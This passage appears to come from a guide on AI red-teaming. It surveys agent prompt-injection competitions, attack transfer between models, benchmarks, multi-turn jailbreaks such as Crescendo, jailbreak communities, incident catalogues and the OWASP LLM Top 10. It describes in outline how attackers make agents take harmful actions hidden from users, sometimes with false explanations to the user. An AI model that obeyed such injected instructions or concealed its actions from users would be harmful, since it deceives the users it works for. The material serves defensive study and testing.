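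AI Village, the group behind the event, asked for better evidence the next year. In *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, it told entrants to prepare reports on flaws using Inspect, a software framework for evaluations. Over two days, 495 people produced 200 reports on one open model, OLMo, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). The organisers had deliberately made claims in OLMo's documentation that the model could not meet, and entrants looked for cases where it fell short. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this edition "less flashy and more procedural".

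AI Village still considered large numbers of results hard for vendors to use. For the third edition, announced in 2025, it asked participants to red-team the evaluations themselves. This could be a better use of a crowd, because a mistake in a widely used evaluation can hide the same weakness in many models.

### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Gray Swan's challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded and that every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour tested. According to Croft in *Agent Red-Teaming*, the success rate ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% depending on the model.

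Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 36.8% and 4.2%. These percentages cannot be shares of all 1.8 million attempts, because the combined figure is 12.7% (see the discussion of attempts and submissions). They are therefore more useful for comparing the two routes than for predicting how often an attack will work. They suggest that a team with limited time should test the email assistant's inbox before its chat window.

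More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but it was not much harder to attack. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly harder to attack and made almost no difference to o3-mini. One attack template, with a blank for the harmful task, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

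Croft reports that one of the top competitors achieved 924 successes. The competition had 22 models and 44 scenarios, so there were at most 968 combinations to beat. If all 924 successes were on different combinations, this person beat about 95% of them. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the competition, when entrants had already practised on other models, and think this may have made o3 look more vulnerable.

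### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Arena's first full competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as a mailbox or a shopping service, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Dziemian and colleagues left four pilot scenarios out of their main results.

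#### Hiding the attack from the user

Entrants had to make the agent carry out the harmful action without any sign of it in the final answer. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. The researchers added this requirement because most users read only the final answer, and few would search a long record of tool calls for something suspicious.

A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with 7 as the threshold. The researchers based that threshold on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. In seven of the 41 scenarios, only the program judged the attack, so hiding the attack did not affect the result.

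Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The table shows the models with the lowest and highest rates and two other Claude models. Dividing a model's attack success rate by the share of harmful actions that also passed the language-model judge gives a rough estimate of how often the agent took a harmful action, whether or not it passed the judge.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Harmful actions that also passed the second judge | Estimated rate of harmful actions |
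|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% | 2% |

The published rates therefore understate how often agents did what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times that for Claude Opus 4.5, but Gemini carried out harmful actions only about eight times as often. The published rate matters more when a warned user could still reverse the harm, and the estimate in the last column matters more when nobody can, as with a leaked price list.

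Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with tools, 3.1% on agents operating a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. The researchers suspect that the rate for coding agents was lower because those scenarios were based on records of real work and so looked more like the models' safety training. Many of the tool scenarios used another model to simulate the tools' replies. If the researchers are right, more realistic tests of an email assistant might produce lower rates too.

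Again, a model's ability did not reliably predict its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 get similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. The most successful strategy was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which is consistent with Ye and colleagues' findings on role confusion. But it worked in only 4.3% of attempts, and most other strategies worked in 3% to 4%. Success rates varied much more between models than between strategies.

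#### Transfer between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Success rates depended heavily on which model an attack had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus.

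The researchers suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits a weakness that many models share. Entrants may also have developed their attacks on easier models and kept improving them until they beat Opus, in which case the attacks would work on the easier models too. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and 44 attacks is a small sample. If half of them work on another model, the 95% interval is about 36% to 64%, even if the attacks are independent.

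Under either explanation, an attack that beats a resistant model is worth trying on every other model the company uses, but if attacks collected from weak models fail against a strong one, that is little evidence that the strong model is safe.

#### Limits of the results

Entrants knew much more than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, including details such as the identifier of the email to mark as read. A stranger writing to a company's email assistant would have to guess these things. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters, and most of the models ran without the reasoning step they might use in a real product.

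Other features of the competition could have made agents look safer. The agent had only one turn to do the harm, so an entrant could not build up to it over several emails. The organisers judged each submission on a single run, so the result for any one attack is unreliable.

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The researchers also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four of these groups each came from a single person. The largest group presented the agent's situation as a simulation and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If a few of these participants had not entered, some models might have looked considerably safer.

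Dziemian and colleagues calculated their rates by averaging the attempts of experts with those of beginners. A skilled attacker with the same information could do better than 0.5% against Opus, so they go too far in describing the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind.

### Benchmarks built from competition attacks

Gray Swan has turned the attacks from both competitions into benchmarks. For the 2025 challenge, the researchers rechecked the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in total. They then tested 19 models, including some that had not been in the challenge. With one attack per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten, most models failed in nearly all of them. The Arena's benchmark consists of the 2,679 attacks in the transfer test.

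These collections contain many ideas that a small research team would probably have missed, but they are a biased sample. The Arena's benchmark has 344 attacks that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that beat Opus. Opus failed on 2.5% of the benchmark, but a resistant model can score well largely because most of the attacks were only good enough to beat weaker models.

The comparison is also biased toward newer models, because the researchers did not select any attacks for having beaten them. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, failed on 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The bias is too small to explain this improvement. Even assuming that all 344 attacks chosen for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on it again, it failed on about 37% of the others.

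*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's testing centre, CAISI, presents competitions as a way to keep security tests up to date. The organisers of the 2025 challenge planned to keep its leaderboard private and update the benchmark with attacks from later competitions.

### Who receives the attacks

Dziemian and colleagues released the Arena's data in tiers:

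| Recipient | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The test kit, with scenarios and judges; 95 attacks that beat Qwen but no closed model |
| Researchers who ask | An evaluation on the full set of 2,679 attacks |
| AI companies that took part | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The British and American government institutes | The full competition data |

Withholding most of the text makes sense while the attacks still work, for the same reasons as with the price-list attack. It also limits how quickly developers can train models to pass the benchmark without making them safer in general.

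The main problem with the tiers is that they keep the most useful attacks from some companies that need them. OpenAI receives attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, but not the 44 that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, even though at least 44% of those worked on each of the other models. The attacks on open-weight models that it receives often transfer poorly to stronger models. The government institutes have the full data and could pass attacks on to every affected company, which would help with the lack of sharing between competitors that Longpre and colleagues found.

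The company with the email assistant gets much less than a model's maker does. It can put its own attacks into the test kit or request an evaluation, but it would learn little from the 95 public attacks about an assistant built on a strong model. Outsiders also can't check the judges' verdicts against the full data. This matters because Anthropic proposed the competition, advised on its design and made the three models with the lowest rates in the table. Anonymous names and a shared set of judges reduce the risk of favouritism, but an independent check would be better evidence.

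Microsoft, by contrast, published the attacks from its email contest, as *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes. Any developer of an email assistant can use them, and researchers can reanalyse them with a different judge. Microsoft also wanted to teach people about indirect injection. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), a prize winner whose job involved training language models said the contest had made them rethink the importance of safety.

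Open publication gives attackers the same material, but withholding the text of attacks doesn't keep every idea secret. Entrants still know their own attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues' paper includes short, simplified examples of each strategy. A reasonable compromise would be to share new attacks immediately with every company whose models they affect, then publish them once they no longer work on models in common use. Researchers could then check old results.

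#### The US recipient's new name

The American institute that receives the full data has changed its name twice since it helped judge the 2025 challenge as the US AI Safety Institute. It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when the Arena paper came out in March 2026, and its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that the government planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

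The centre has said it will use the attack data to improve its own security tests and advise on future competitions. It also works with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies on evaluation methods, so before taking part, some entrants may want a clear statement of who else in government can see their attacks.

### The 2026 rounds and the relaunched Arena

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the Arena quarterly, but Gray Swan has run it more often. Reflection AI lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then in April, June, July and August. Frequent rounds make it possible to test new models against recent attacks. Comparing results across rounds doesn't automatically show whether agents are getting safer, because the scenarios and entrants change along with the models.

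On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a competition called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the competition offered $300,000 in prizes, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. The sponsors were Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, whose Beam model was among the targets.

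The new competition tests production agent harnesses, the software companies use to run a model as an agent in a real product. This is much closer to red-teaming an application, because the harness controls which tools the model can use and what happens to its requests. The public Arena also now uses models with their safeguards on. Its success rates will not be directly comparable with those from the first competition, which ran with the vendors' filters off, but they should be more relevant to a company choosing a finished agent.

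Realistic agents need stronger containment. Gray Swan and outside testers try to break out of the simulated environments before entrants use them, and the company monitors the agents for signs of escape. A person must direct each agent, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent faces a ban from the current and future competitions. For private tests, which sometimes use models without safeguards, Gray Swan vets the participants and requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements.

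The work has also become harder for newcomers. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for persuading chatbots, but planting an attack where an agent will find it takes more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The relaunched Arena offers training certificates and beginners' challenges that stay open between competitions. If these don't bring in enough skilled people, the success rate could fall because the attackers are less skilled, even if the agents are no safer.

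In an open challenge in June 2026, people made 6,000 attempts to attack one person's AI assistant, and all of them failed. If the attempts were independent, this would put the success rate below about 0.05% for attackers like those who took part. Such a result is hard to interpret. Willison (2026) took it as a sign that model makers' training against injections was working, but he still advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

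## Forums, blogs and shared catalogues of attacks

Most attack techniques reach testers outside competitions. Someone describes a trick in public, others copy and rename it, and eventually a testing tool or catalogue includes it. Crescendo, the automated form of gradual escalation, spread this way over about two years.

### How Crescendo became a standard test

People who attacked models for fun were already using gradual escalation when Inie and colleagues interviewed them in the winter of 2022–23. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (April 2024), Microsoft researchers Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan named the method Crescendo and measured its effectiveness. Each request in a Crescendo conversation builds on the model's previous answer. The researchers reported the attack to the affected companies and wrote a program to carry it out. On a set of harmful requests, the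 program did 29–61% better against GPT-4 than rival methods.

Microsoft's PyRIT included Crescendo by October 2024, and promptfoo offers it too, so a tester can run it without reading the paper. MITRE ATLAS covers Crescendo under its existing general entry for jailbreaks. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a free dataset that volunteers can add to, is more detailed, with one entry for every promptfoo strategy and every garak probe. Crescendo therefore qualifies for an entry because promptfoo tests for it, whether or not anyone has used it to do harm.

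Each stage made Crescendo easier to use but left out some of the evidence. The paper reports which models the researchers attacked and how they judged the answers, while a tester who selects Crescendo from a tool's menu sees only the name. The tool may also use a different attacker model and judge, so the paper's figures don't predict the tool's results. If the attack fails, the application may be resistant, or the attacker model may be bad at holding a conversation.

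In June 2025, NeuralTrust published a related attack called Echo Chamber, which also works through a series of innocent-looking messages. In July, the company combined the two methods against xAI's Grok 4, within days of the model's release. The warning was useful, but NeuralTrust sells protection against such attacks, and a new name attracts more attention than another variant of gradual escalation. Before adding a newly named attack to a test plan, testers should check whether it exploits a weakness that their existing tests miss.

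### Where people share attacks informally

| Channel | Who takes part | What earns credit | How fast claims spread | How people check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Hobbyists, researchers, company staff | Being first | Within hours | Others try the attack and reply; a screenshot leaves out the failed attempts |
| Discord servers | Groups that refine attacks together | Standing within the group | Within hours, but often unseen by outsiders | Members rerun the attack |
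| Reddit | Mostly people using pseudonyms | Votes | Within days | Comments on whether it still works |
| GitHub collections | Volunteers who compile other people's prompts | Stars from users | Slowly, and old copies remain | Anyone can run the prompts, but many lists omit the model and date |
| Researchers' blogs | Specialists writing under their own names | A dated post and the vendor's thanks | Often only after a fix | Detailed steps, recordings and sometimes the vendor's confirmation |
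| Conference talks | Specialists and security companies | A place on the programme | Over months | Organisers review proposals; speakers give demonstrations |

Findings shared through the fastest channels are checked the least. A post claiming that a new model has been "jailbroken" may be based on one answer out of 50 attempts, and that answer may be wrong or harmless. Popularity is also weak evidence that an attack works, because people vote for attacks that are funny or easy to copy.

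Blogs are slower but much more useful to a tester. Johann Rehberger, who writes *Embrace The Red*, usually explains how an attack passes through each part of a product, shows it working and says when he told the vendor. In August 2025 he published a series on flaws in AI agents, with a new post almost every day. Willison collects other people's findings, explains what they have in common and often coins the terms for them, such as "prompt injection" and "the lethal trifecta". He attacks fewer products himself than Rehberger does.

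Credit tends to go to whoever publishes first, which discourages private reporting. The security company Preamble says it reported what is now called prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, four months before Goodside's public examples and Willison's post. Most people still credit Goodside with the discovery and Willison with the name.

Researchers also publish because they don't know whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and that developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of flaw. They think this confusion leads people to post more jailbreaks on social media. If so, making reporting pages clearer could be an easier way to reduce careless publication than warning researchers.

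#### Jailbreak communities in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (2024), the best-known measurement of these communities, is now mainly of historical interest. Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks and grouped them into 131 communities of similar prompts. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

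The researchers found that people were moving from forums to websites that collect prompts. This made jailbreaks easier to find but separated them from the comments in which users reported failures. Five prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

Those success rates don't measure how well the attacks work on current models, and the study did not have access to private servers. Still, some prompts lasted a long time, and the British institute later succeeded with basic jailbreaks. Both are reasons to include old public attacks in a first scan.

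### What the shared catalogues record

Several organisations maintain more permanent records. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques grouped by the attacker's goal, with case studies. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, describes weaknesses in models and systems. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and relies heavily on news reports.

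Anyone can submit to all three, about any company's system. The details of their forms come from Longpre and colleagues' comparison of reporting systems:

| | MITRE ATLAS | AVID | AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Incidents of all kinds | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards |
| Required fields | 15 | 6 | 7 |
| Anonymous reports | No | No | Yes |
| Passes reports to other organisations | Yes | No | No |
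| Public disclosure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most useful for | Naming a technique and finding related ones | Looking up a weakness in a particular model or system | Finding out what has gone wrong in use |
| Usually missing | How often the technique works | Whether anyone has exploited the weakness | The technical cause |

The bottom two rows are a general guide, since individual entries vary. The public disclosure row covers reports sent through the form. MITRE publishes ATLAS case studies, but an organisation that reports an incident may not want to be identified.

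The databases complement one another. If the email assistant had leaked its price list to a real attacker, the team could use ATLAS to describe the hidden instruction in standard terms, AVID to hold a technical account of the weakness, and AIID to record what happened to the customers. None of these databases would replace the team's own, more detailed finding.

Combining the records is difficult because each database classifies them differently. AIID has drawn on an existing classification of harms, while the OECD and AIAAIC, which run two other incident collections, each developed their own. A "data leak" in one database may be classified elsewhere as a privacy harm, a confidentiality impact or an exfiltration technique.

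#### One dataset's definition of an incident

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* brings together material from ATLAS, AVID, AIID, vulnerability databases, vendors' reports and dozens of security blogs, including Rehberger's. Every entry needs at least one public link that readers can check. The collection leaves out cases of bias and unfairness unless they also involve a security failure, so a biased recruitment tool would not qualify by itself.

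In the dataset, an incident can be a real attack or misuse, a published vulnerability, an attack that researchers demonstrated, or a red-team finding with enough detail to repeat. This range is useful to a tester looking for ideas, but it makes the total a poor measure of harm. Garak's probes alone could add more than 190 incidents in which nobody was harmed. Filtering the entries by category would give a better count of attacks.

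A program merges entries that share a CVE number, an identifier from another database or a web address, or that have similar titles and appeared within a year of each other. These rules will catch most copies of a news story, but they can miss two companies' accounts of one technique under different names and may wrongly merge separate flaws with similar titles. When merged entries have different severity ratings, the program keeps the highest, so the dataset will tend to overstate severity wherever one source exaggerates it.

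Catalogues also lag behind events. According to the news site Claw Times, OWASP's round-up of exploits for the first quarter of 2026 covered nothing after 11 April, so it missed a run of serious flaws in agent software that began on 14 April. Testers who rely on a quarterly summary need to check vendors' advisories as well.

### Private sharing between AI companies

Some of the most useful information is not in public catalogues. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. MITRE started a more open scheme in October 2024, in which organisations submit incidents and participants receive anonymised versions.

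Private sharing suits attacks that no patch can reliably stop. A company can warn its competitors without giving the text of the attack to criminals, and can discuss an incident it would never admit to in public. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't see how many reports the companies share or whether a warning has ever led to a repair. Longpre and colleagues found that developers seldom seem to pass reports to competitors. Companies may be using the Forum's agreement without outsiders knowing, but a tester can't count on a report to one company reaching the rest.

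Most businesses that build applications on rented models are also outside the Forum, which is for companies that develop the most advanced models. The email assistant's owner would depend on its supplier to pass on a warning. The owner could ask for this in the contract, including notice of any attack the supplier has reproduced but can't yet prevent.

### The OWASP community

OWASP is open to volunteers, who draft its guides in working groups and comment on one another's proposals. Its GenAI Security Project has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, but far fewer people write the documents. The project also offers practice targets such as FinBot, a simulated finance assistant that people can attack legally. These targets teach techniques well, but a successful attack on one doesn't prove anything about a real product.

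The OWASP AI Exchange draws on open contributions and a selected group of experts. OWASP says its 384 pages of guidance helped shape the international security standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. A technique first described in a blog post can therefore influence what regulators expect of companies.

The community's most widely used document is the Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) dated the current edition 3 August, but did not announce it formally until September. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a guide for Taiwanese practitioners, noted that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition on 12 August and told visitors that no newer one existed. The new edition was on a different page of the same site. Anyone citing the list in a test plan should give the year, because most of the ranks have changed:

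| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it could mean for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A supplier's message gives the assistant orders |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | An answer includes salaries |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant can send mail without approval |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Someone has tampered with a software package it uses |
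| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone has corrupted data used to train the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | One email sets off hundreds of paid model calls |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A summary invents a payment deadline |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | The assistant reveals its instructions or list of tools |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The search index ignores document permissions |
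| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The interface loads an image address that contains private data |

Hidden context exposure, called "system prompt leakage" in 2025, now also covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all hidden context.

Eric sorted the entries by the defences that OWASP recommends. For six, the main defences are limiting permissions, checking authorisation outside the model and handling its output safely. Supply chain vulnerabilities and poisoning can do damage before any user sends a request, unbounded consumption exhausts a budget, and misinformation misleads people. Limiting permissions would not fully cover these four.

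### Votes and incidents in the 2026 ranking

Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used classifiers to sort them, succeeding with 6,639 (86%). The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the document at length, and the security company ReversingLabs, which interviewed the project's founder, Steve Wilson. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, gives the same figures. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) refers only to "thousands of real-world incidents".

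OWASP gave the vote more weight because the list is meant to express a consensus, which a single unusual year of data could otherwise overturn. The data's one-quarter weight is still enough to move an entry when the data and the vote differ widely.

The two rankings differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom of the practitioners' ranking but near the top of the one based on incident data. OWASP's explanation is that a model's wrong answer now often leads to a tool call or a decision, so the damage extends beyond a misleading sentence in a chat. Misinformation is seventh in the combined ranking. This supports keeping false payment details among the email assistant's unacceptable outcomes, even if the team finds hidden instructions more interesting.

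Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked nearly the same by votes as by incidents.

#### Does a low count mean that defences work?

OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work hard to stop these attacks and few successful ones reach public databases. This is possible, but vulnerability databases would contain few cases even if defences were poor, because prompt injections often fit badly into CVE records and several large bounty programmes exclude many of them.

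Classification could also lower the count. EchoLeak began with a prompt injection, disclosed sensitive information and depended on faulty handling of the model's output, so a classifier that has to choose one category could count it under any of these three risks. The large number of misinformation cases may partly reflect the database of AI harms, since a journalist can recognise a chatbot's false answer more easily than a hidden instruction.

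Companies' own logs would be better evidence of whether defences explain the low count. If they do, the logs should contain many real attempts that a filter or permission check blocked. If the logs contain few attempts of any kind, attackers may be using easier methods.

The weights alone don't explain OWASP's final order. OWASP probably combined scores that reflected how far apart the risks were, and a large lead in the vote kept prompt injection on top. Suppose it had averaged the ranks instead, and prompt injection came first in the vote and 11th in the incidents. Prompt injection would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it came second in both, would score 2 and take first place. The exact order of neighbouring entries matters little for a test plan.

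The evidence for the rise of excessive agency is stronger because both votes and incidents support it. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize, quoted by ReversingLabs, disagrees and argues that an agent needs freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses. His argument is a fair warning against restricting everything, but an assistant could be free to propose repairs and still need approval to send a price list to a stranger.

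OWASP also publishes a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first released in December 2025. The LLM list covers the model as one component of a product, and the agentic list covers a model that acts through tools and remembers what it has done, so testing the email assistant requires both.

### How reliable is the shared knowledge?

Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. For example, a security company might publish an attack, news sites summarise the post, a database link to the news, and a later report cite the database. A tester who finds all four sources should check whether they lead back to the same experiment. If an independent team reproduced the attack on another date, or the vendor confirmed the flaw, that is much stronger evidence than another article.

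Commercial interests affect which attacks get attention. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. OWASP's September announcement included endorsements from several firms that sell AI security products. Michael Bargury, who endorsed the list, co-founded Zenity, which sells security for agents, and presented attacks on Microsoft's Copilot at Black Hat in 2024. People who sell security products have a reason to publicise weaknesses that their products address, and little reason to report that a free permission setting would have been enough. Many of their findings are still sound, and people who work on a problem every day often know most about it.

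Most of the catalogues and blogs are in English, and a dataset built by searching for English keywords will miss some reports in other languages. A low count of reported vulnerabilities in Indonesian applications, for example, could mean that the applications are safe, that nobody has tested them or that the findings are in Indonesian. A team with users in another country should search that country's forums and ask local testers.

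People rarely post about failed attacks, and none of the four kinds of material in *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a failed attempt. In Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, about 28 attempts failed for each one that succeeded, so a forum that showed only the successes would lead newcomers to greatly overestimate how often attacks work. Reports of failures would also save testers work if they included the model, the date and the number of attempts.

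Criminals also read this material. *Malla* (2024), by Lin, Cui and colleagues, examined 212 malicious services built on language models and sold through underground markets, mostly in 2023. The services relied on eight models, and the researchers recovered 182 prompts used to get round the protections of the commercial ones. Some sellers were reselling access to an ordinary model with a jailbreak prompt added. The study shows that a working prompt can have market value, but it is old and doesn't show how many of the prompts came from public forums.

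The more detail a publication gives, the more it can help criminals. The email assistant's owner can learn what to test from an ATLAS entry on indirect injection, but the entry doesn't include a message that works. A GitHub collection of tested prompts, by contrast, saves an attacker most of the effort. Teams that use such a collection should read the prompts first and run them only against their test copy. The file is untrusted text and could hijack an agent asked to sort it.
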